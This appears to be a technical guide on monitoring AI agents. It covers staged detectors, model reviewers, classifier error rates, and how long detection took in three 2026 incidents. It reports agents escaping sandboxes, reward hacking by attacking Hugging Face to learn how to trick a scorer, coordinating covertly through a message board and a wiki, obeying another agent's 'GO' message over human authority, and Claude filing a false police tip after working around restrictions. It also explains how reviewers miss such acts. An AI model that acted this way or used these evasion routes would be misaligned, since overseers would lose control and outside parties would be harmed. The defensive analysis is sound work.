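Monitors that score every session usually pass the highest-scoring ones to a slower, more accurate check before a person sees them. Often this is a model reviewer, a language model that reads the trace and judges whether the agent misbehaved. Suppose each review costs €0.10 and scoring costs almost nothing. Reviewing all one million monthly sessions in the earlier example would cost €100,000, compared with about €1,000 for only the 10,089 that raised alerts.

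If the reviewer keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, the numbers fall like this:

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the score | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the reviewer | 81 | 200 | 29% |

People now have 281 alerts to read, which takes about 14 hours instead of 504.

Two mediocre filters work well in sequence because each multiplies the odds that a session is bad by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000. The score multiplies them by 0.90/0.01 = 90, to 1 to 111, and the reviewer then multiplies them by 0.90/0.02 = 45, to 1 to 2.5. An operator could also cut false alerts to 200 by raising the score's threshold, but with the bell curves from the earlier table, the score alone would then catch only about 53 bad sessions.

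### What the reviewer cannot recover

The ten bad sessions that scored below the threshold never reach the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise the monitor's detection rate above 90%. The score therefore needs a looser threshold when a reviewer follows it than when it raises alerts by itself. With the same bell curves, allowing a false-positive rate of 5% would raise the score's detection rate to about 97.5%. The reviewer would read about 50,000 sessions and keep 88 bad ones and 1,000 harmless ones. This would catch seven more incidents for roughly €4,000 of extra model review and 40 extra hours of human reading. If the human reading costs €60 an hour, each additional catch would cost about €950.

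This assumes that the reviewer dismisses 98% of the false alerts. Those alerts are the strangest harmless sessions of the month, and an export for the auditors that was flagged because it resembled theft may look like theft to the reviewer too. If the reviewer kept 20% of the false alerts, 2,000 of them would remain and precision would be only 4%. Operators should therefore measure a reviewer's false-positive rate on flagged sessions, because its rate on random sessions will probably be lower.

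A second check can lose most of its benefit if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two fast classifiers with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. On the texts where one of the classifiers was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. Passing the uncertain cases to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

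That study was about grading rather than monitoring, and both kinds of judge in it read the same text. A score based on the order of tool calls and a reviewer that reads the calls' content have less in common, so they may share fewer errors.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells a staged monitor of this kind. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that it was in private preview, available only to selected customers. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical checks and small machine learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The last layer inspects individual tool calls, including their parameters and what came before them.

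The service runs separately from the agent and analyses the agent's usual logs in what Google Cloud calls "near real-time". This adds no delay to the agent's work, but each finding arrives after the action it concerns. Findings appear in Google's security console with a severity level and recommended actions, and someone then has to deal with them.

Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. The user may be copying the catalogue or may just want to read it, and only the later layers have a chance of distinguishing the two.

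The service looks for five kinds of threat, four of them from a list by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security:

- tool misuse, such as dangerous combinations of tools, altered parameters or planted instructions
- abuse of identity and privileges, for example when someone tricks an agent into using access that they lack themselves
- cascading failures, including endless loops and repeated retries
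- rogue agents that abandon their role, bypass safeguards or depart from their instructions
- resource exhaustion, meaning excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity

Concealment has no category of its own, and the service would not notice a stolen key in use on another machine.

The service can monitor an agent only if it runs on Google's Agent Runtime and was built with version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python. The agent's logs must be in Google's US multi-region storage and include full prompts and responses, and the service needs permission to read them. The list of monitored agents leaves out any that don't meet these requirements, so an operator can't use it to find gaps in coverage. The service analyses a listed agent only after someone switches the analysis on.

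Neither Google Cloud nor Pogorelec gives a detection rate, a false-positive rate or the share of sessions that the first layer passes to the second. Customers would have to measure these themselves. Google is working on a way for them to write their own detectors and try them on past traffic. Those trials should help customers estimate false positives more than misses.

### A rule gate in front of a model reviewer

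Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), researchers at Purdue University, published figures for a similar design in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Their gate used fixed rules instead of a statistical score. Some rules match a single action by its type or by patterns in its text. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context followed by an action that sends data out.

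When a rule matches, the system pauses the agent's action while a model reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the task, the recent part of the trace and a description of the rule. The reviewer labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

The rules don't change while the monitor is running, but a language model writes them beforehand. It starts with a single rule that selects every action able to change something or send information out. Over five rounds, it looks at harmful runs that the monitor missed and harmless ones that it flagged, then proposes new rules and new instructions for the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues kept a revision only if it increased this quantity:

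J = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

Zhang and colleagues tested the result on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of simulated workplace tasks. The agents used four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They kept only runs where an automatic check of the outcome and a language model agreed on whether the agent had done harm, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The final test had 81 harmful and 68 safe runs, on tasks not used to tune the rules.

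| Set-up | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than reviewing everything, but its detection rate was about nine percentage points lower. Full review caught ten harmful runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by element number without the button's text. In the other five runs, the reviewer saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

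The lower false-positive rate is less certain than the saving, because it reflects four flagged safe runs instead of eight. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the tuned version flagged 24.2%. Even with a false-positive rate of 5.9%, only about 0.1% of flagged runs would be harmful if 1 run in 10,000 were harmful.

The detection rate also depends on refusals by Anthropic's safety filters. The filters refused 15 of the 347 review requests from the tuned version, apparently because of harmful content in the traces, and Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a detection. Of the tuned version's 59 detections, 14 rested on a refusal alone. Without those 14, the detection rate would be 55.6%, or possibly higher, because the reviewer never finished those runs. Treating a refusal as an alert is sensible, since all but one came from a harmful run. But a refusal can depend on a single word, since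 one disappeared when the researchers removed "silently" from a request to take screenshots.

Zhang and colleagues also built two small multi-agent systems. In one, an outsider tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a data store destroyed. With or without the gate, the monitor caught all ten attacks on each system and flagged none of the ten harmless runs. The gate reduced token use by 82% and 86%, mostly because it rarely triggered on harmless runs. Savings could be this large in practice, since real traffic is almost entirely harmless. However, the harmless runs in these tests didn't include legitimate sensitive work, which would trigger the gate more often.

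### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The earlier figures of 0.4% false positives and 17% misses are for the two stages combined.

| | False positives, real tool calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

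The fast filter answers only yes or no, and its prompt instructs it to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. These figures imply that the reasoning stage keeps about 5% of the false flags and 89% of the true ones, which is close to the rates for the invented reviewer at the start of this section. They also imply that most of the final misses are actions the filter flagged and the reasoning stage then allowed.

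Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually detected the danger but too readily inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Attempts to correct the classifier by rewording its instructions did more harm than good.

Anthropic doesn't publish a price for each stage. The reasoning stage runs on roughly one in twelve harmless calls, and it uses less compute than one might expect because the system can reuse most of the fast filter's processing.

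The classifier can block actions as well as observe them, because no tool call runs until the classifier has approved it. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. Two related checks only issue warnings. A probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds its warning to the text the agent reads. The other check reviews a finished sub-agent's work and adds its warning to the text read by the agent that started it.

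Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of them. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

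An independent, harder test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 requests that were often vague about their target, such as cancelling stale jobs when some of the jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). Of those 115, 51 never reached the classifier because edits to files inside the project skip it. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job wasn't available, the agent could delete the job from a file instead.

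Those 51 actions never reached either stage. The exemption for project files is reasonable for source code but not for a file that controls running jobs. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues chose cases close to the boundary of what the user had authorised, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures from ordinary work, but they show how much a monitor's error rates depend on the requests it handles.

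### Activation probes as a first filter

The most detailed costs come from a system with a different purpose. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions:

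| Version | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

In the third version, the small classifier checked everything and cost a third as much per check as the larger one, which checked about 10% of the traffic. The total cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the total because so few cases reached the larger one.

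Replacing the small classifier with a probe removed most of that extra computing, because a probe reuses activations that Claude computes anyway. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the more careful classifier, and the complete system refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the complete system added about 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

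For exchanges that reach the classifier, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, rather than letting the classifier overrule the probe. This works because the errors of a probe and a classifier differ more than those of two separate classifiers. It is the opposite of what Rao and Callison-Burch found, and it suggests that a second stage is most useful when it uses different evidence from the first.

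In normal use, the system checks the answer as Claude writes it and stops the answer if it flags something. The 5.5% and 0.05% figures, however, come from a shadow deployment, in which the system only recorded what it would have done. Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The apparent gain in resistance to jailbreaks is also uncertain because it is based on one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000.

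Other developers also check in stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google design with two thresholds, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model reviews only those that score between the thresholds. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI screens for biological misuse with a fast classifier that detects the topic, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the answer.

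### Where model reviewers go wrong

**Inconsistent verdicts** are the easiest weakness to measure. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a model compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times with its randomness setting at zero, and its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the pairs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of such comparisons changed on an identical rerun. Many of the pairs in both tests were close in quality, so these figures overstate how often a reviewer's verdicts would change on clear cases.

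A more relevant test gave better results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge eight times, for each of 774 agent runs, whether the agent had admitted leaving files unread. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

Operators can reduce this kind of noise by repeating the review. If a reviewer flags a particular harmless session one time in ten, the majority of three independent reviews will flag it only 2.8% of the time. Repeating the review doesn't help when the reviewer misjudges a session every time.

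**Missed details** are sometimes absent from the trace, like the files that a helper script opens. A reviewer can also have all the evidence and misread it. *PreAct-Bench* examined the reasoning of Qwen3 models that had failed to predict harm. In some cases, the model treated a plan as safe because it followed formal-looking procedures or had a harmless stated goal. In others, it assessed each step in isolation or required proof before it would flag harm. An instruction to consider the steps together might help with some of these failures, though the study doesn't test that.

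Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model that reads the trace. The agent's own explanations can also mislead it. For example, Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that a real attack was only a simulation.

Auto mode's classifier avoids much of this because it is given only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, adding that text made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. But without tool results, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up.

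**Errors shared with the agent** are a particular risk when the reviewer uses the same model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, which often rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one setting, a reviewer became five times as likely to approve a code change that followed planted instructions. In another, the AUC for telling working code from broken code fell from 99% to 89% when the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it.

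Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, so a simple remedy is to start a new session and present the trace as outside material. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated. A test on stored examples from other models can therefore make a self-reviewing agent look safer than it is.

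A new session doesn't remove blind spots that two models have in common. One measure of these is error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of cases that two reviewers both get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two reviewers that are each 90% accurate should match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases by chance. If they match in 94%, k is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. In that case, the second reviewer also gets wrong seven of every ten cases that the first gets wrong, compared with one in ten if their errors were independent.

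*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to include each model's confidence. It found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. Those models are now old, but the trend is a reason to doubt that better reviewers will also be more independent.

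Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage added 10 percentage points of accuracy where errors were least similar (error consistency of 0.34) and 3 points where they were most similar (0.65), although the study compared only six arrangements. Adding more reviewers also has limits. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

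An operator can measure how much two candidate reviewers' misses overlap by running both on the same planted cases and counting the cases that both miss. This takes a few hundred cases, because with only 30, reviewers that each miss 10% would have just three misses apiece to compare.

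## How long detection took in three incidents of 2026

A monitor's error rates don't show how long an agent can misbehave before a person finds out and stops it. This took weeks in three incidents of 2026: an intrusion into the company Hugging Face, the takeover of an old German wiki, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Adding a monitor helps only if none was running where the agent was working. Delays may also occur because people fail to connect several weak signals, or because someone sees an alert and decides not to act on it.

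### OpenAI's missed signals

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Their task was ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work.

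The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

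| Date | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages | None |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices this and the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to the evaluation and let the run continue |
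| 4–5 July | The package store fails under the agents' traffic | Responders find that agents control the store, take it offline and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
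| 19 July | The security tool flags unusual identity-related API calls | Staff begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The alert about identity-related API calls (requests to the services that manage accounts and permissions) came 68 days after the first note and almost eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

Even then, the alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its link to the intrusion on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had stopped after the intrusion, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

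In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered.

Staff saw the alert of 27 June and traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route through the network. The agents had obtained administrator access to the store the day before. Staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. ExploitGym is supposed to involve hacking, so it was probably easy to see the activity as part of the exercise. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because the alert was correct. Staff had no rule about which findings must stop a run. OpenAI has since adopted rules for paging staff and pausing activity.

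The most thorough response before 19 July began after the package store failed under heavy use by the agents. The people repairing it discovered unauthorised accounts and software. They fixed the known flaws and removed a password that many agents shared. But they treated the problem as one of vulnerable software, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, and they soon found another flaw in the store.

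The last delay, on 19 July, was the shortest. Between the alert at 12:03 UTC and the first shutdowns at 17:37, agents still read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. One agent solved an assigned task three minutes before the shutdowns began.

Most of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers to check its key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a review based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, so it did not cover the earlier warnings or the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's account of the missed signals is more believable because it is unflattering to the company, but it may be incomplete.

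### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the same agents much sooner, using passive telemetry and a staged monitor. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model separates real warnings from everyday noise in security records. Correlating several of these warnings flagged the intrusion.

The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off their network access. Detection and containment therefore took less than two days from the first code execution.

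Two days is still a long time for agents this fast. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions for that Saturday, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, the agents have taken about 160 more actions by the time a responder arrives half an hour after an alert.

Early signals apparently failed to bring in a responder. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but their severity was not raised as it should have been, so nobody had the whole picture while the attack was running. In the slightly different account in knightmare's blog post *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (2026), the tools had linked some of the signals but did not escalate them to the engineer on call.

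The accounts differ on how much the software had connected, but both describe a failure to escalate. The main intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since addressed escalation by having high-severity signals page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. Raising the severity of every weak signal enough to catch single probes would have produced more alerts than the staff could handle. A post-mortem of the incident that Lee helped write recommends placing fake credentials and fake systems where an intruder will find them. No legitimate task uses a fake credential, so even one attempt to use it is strong evidence of an intrusion. This method is well suited to catching agents because they try many paths and can't easily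 distinguish a fake credential from a real one.

Hugging Face's investigation also showed that a complete log can be hard to read. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. The agents also sent instructions and results through ordinary public services, which a monitor that looks for disreputable addresses would not flag.

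The investigators needed a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused to process the attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. An operator whose second check depends on a hosted model should find out in advance whether that model will analyse real attack material.

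### Connecting signals across agents

The intrusion spanned many sessions. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini reports that they sent 70,000 messages. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and designed a way to extract files, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. A monitor that scores each session separately evaluates only a small part of such a campaign at a time.

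Counting the same weak signal across sessions can reveal what no single session shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of harmless sessions write a file to an unfamiliar shared folder. In 1,000 harmless sessions, an operator would expect about 10 to do so. If the sessions are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

A day with 40 such sessions is therefore more than nine standard deviations above the mean. None of the 40 would justify an alert on its own, since one session in a hundred does the same thing on an ordinary day.

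Sessions are rarely independent, though. A software update might send 40 agents to the same new folder for a harmless reason. The count shows only that the sessions have something in common, so a reviewer still has to find out what. Reading three or four sessions would usually be enough to tell an update from a message board.

To do this, the operator has to know which agent did what. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package store, so they could not be told apart by account name. Giving each session its own identity makes the count possible. knightmare recommends recording one task identifier in the logs of the model, the network and the identity system, so that a person on call sees one event instead of four small ones.

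Simple counts can also hide a worsening problem. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly flat during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Each unauthorised message therefore needs a severity rating as well.

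The task itself was another useful clue. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that a model had solved. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. A monitor can therefore pay closer attention to long sessions on unsolved tasks, without reading any messages.

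### Why a test in hindsight is weaker evidence

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring mainly on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research evaluations. It has since revised the system and extended it to training and evaluation. OpenAI concludes that the current version would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

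This is plausible because the models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, so a reader of that text would have had much more evidence than a tool monitoring account activity. The finding also puts the July delay in the first category, since nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning where they were working.

However, the finding is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI tested a system that it had revised after studying the incident, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this type of behaviour. Recognising a known case is easier than recognising the next one, which may look different. Anthropic replayed a reasoning-based monitor on its own incidents, where the answers were also known, and the monitor still missed one of the attacks.

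OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. A monitor that flagged everything would have caught the agents too, and staff could easily have overlooked one correct alert among many false ones.

The claim covers only the sending of a page, which does not itself stop an agent. On 27 June, staff had a correct alert, traced its source and let the run continue, and they might have done the same on 9 or 10 July. "More than a day" also may not have been early enough for everyone, because agents were already running commands in another company's environment on the cloud service Modal by the morning of 9 July, about 44 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

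Other tests that OpenAI ran afterwards have similar limits. In preliminary experiments, its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This supports using the system, but without results on harmless runs, it doesn't show how often the system would interrupt them.

The result may also depend on how openly these models reasoned. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its next model, Astra, found that its reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The same monitor could therefore miss an identical attack by a newer model.

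Stronger evidence would come from fixing the monitor and its threshold in advance, running it on new sessions and recording every page the monitor sends, including false alarms. If no misbehaviour occurs naturally, the test can include planted cases.

### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

While some OpenAI agents were leaving notes in the package store, others were using a public wiki for the same purpose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed web-search tasks and used the wiki to exchange answers, links and ways of escaping their sandboxes.

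The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents put up backups. On 21 June, someone browsed the site from an address on OpenAI's network, and the edits stopped the next day. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI took about four weeks to notice. The company has not said when it learned of the activity.

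The wiki received almost 600 edits a day, when it normally had two a year, so any baseline of the site's activity would have revealed the anomaly. The edits were also easy to group, because about 98.5% came from one cloud provider's addresses, even though the agents used more than 3,700 names. OpenAI had no such baseline for the wiki, and a visit to an obscure site is ordinary for an agent doing web searches.

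Edits to outside sites should have stood out in OpenAI's own network logs, because a web-search task requires an agent to read pages and hardly ever to edit them. A rule that flags data submitted to outside sites could have caught the first posts. It would miss some cases, because an agent can also put a message into the web address it requests, as OpenAI describes agents doing on a shared page during training. Thousands of edits to one small site would still be easy to notice.

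Someone at OpenAI probably noticed the wiki edits, but the company treated the episode as a research matter rather than a security incident. Five days after the edits stopped, its on-call staff looked at a message board in the package store and decided not to stop the run. They might have decided differently if they had known that other agents had just used a public wiki to spread sandbox escapes. Missing this connection was especially serious because evidence of both episodes was inside one company within the same week.

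The public learned of the wiki only on 4 September, 103 days after the first post, when outside researchers published their report. TechSpot dates their discovery to late August. They could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept its edit history. Within days, other volunteers had found more sites that agents had used, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounts. Both groups used only public records and found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed.

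### A false tip to the police

In the third incident, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the wider problem on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

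The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of these actions as minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Because the two months include both detection and reporting, Anthropic may have found the tip somewhat before the police heard about it.

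A delay that long suggests that no live monitor was checking for such submissions, although an ignored alert would look the same from outside. A statistical score would have had little signal to detect, because one completed form barely changes an agent's traffic and filling in forms is normal work for an agent that uses a browser. The wiki agents, by contrast, produced thousands of edits.

The rule about submissions to outside sites would be more useful here, because it can trigger on a single event. The operator could hold each submission until a model reviewer has compared its text and destination with the task. If the task doesn't call for contacting the police, a murder tip should be one of the easier cases to recognise. The rule would produce many false alarms for an agent that books hotels, so the operator should list the sites each agent may submit data to.

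### What applies to deployed agents

None of these incidents came from an ordinary customer deployment. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents ran without the company's usual safety filters, in some runs had far more time to reason than its products allow, and faced tasks that may have been impossible. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production Codex instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how often a company's invoicing or coding agent will do anything similar.

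The delays are more likely to recur, because most had little to do with testing. Companies also let agents share passwords, keep network and identity logs in separate systems, and leave weekend alerts until Monday. Their agents face impossible tasks whenever a file is missing or a tool is broken. Hugging Face's systems were in normal production use, so its experience applies directly to any company that another organisation's agents might attack.

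Unlike OpenAI, customers may not receive the model's reasoning. Their agents will also misbehave less often than OpenAI's did, so a larger share of alerts will be false. But most business agents have narrower tasks than an agent in a hacking test, so their misbehaviour is easier to recognise. Scanning the internal network is plainly wrong for an agent that answers customers' emails, but hard to interpret when the task is to find security flaws.

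An operator can measure each part of the delay by planting a harmless imitation of misbehaviour in ordinary traffic without telling the staff on duty. The operator then records when the act occurs, when the monitor flags it, when a person opens the alert and when the agent stops. If the monitor flags the act within two minutes but nobody opens the alert for nine hours, better scoring will barely shorten the delay. Some of these drills should take place at weekends, and some should spread the signs of misbehaviour over several agents, so that no single session looks serious enough to wake anyone.

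## Acting on a score

An alert prevents harm only if a person or program acts on it. Responses range from logging the score to revoking the agent's credentials. Stronger responses prevent more harm when the alert is true but do more damage when it is false, and most alerts are false when misbehaviour is rare.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Harm still possible if the alert is true |
|---|---|---|
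| Log the score | Storage | All of it, though investigators have a record |
| Sample for review | A few minutes of reading | Everything until someone reads the trace |
| Ask for confirmation | An interruption, and less attention to the next request | Anything a person approves by mistake |
| Reduce permissions | Some legitimate tasks fail | Misuse of the remaining permissions |
| Hold the action | One step runs late | Other actions, including new attempts at the same goal |
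| Pause the agent | All its work stops, perhaps halfway through a job | Effects of earlier actions, and jobs it has already started elsewhere |
| Revoke its credentials | Everything that shares them stops until someone issues new ones | Use of copied data or of other credentials the agent has found |

Suppose one alert in 100 is true. If holding an action wastes €0.50 of work, the 99 false alerts cost about €50 for every bad session stopped. That total rises to €1,980 if the response is a pause that wastes €20, and to nearly €50,000 if it is a revocation that wastes €500. An operator can afford to hold actions on weak evidence, but revoking credentials automatically requires either much better evidence or a bad session that could cause a very large loss.

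A confirmation must come from a person, through a channel that agents cannot write to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The harness should therefore hold the action until it receives the person's approval directly, regardless of any messages the agent receives.

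Agents tend to look for another route when blocked, so the monitor should examine the few steps after a held action more closely. Claude Code's auto mode, which turns to the user after three blocks in a row, is a reasonable model. Pausing works best if the harness stops passing on tool calls from the agent and any sub-agents, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys it.

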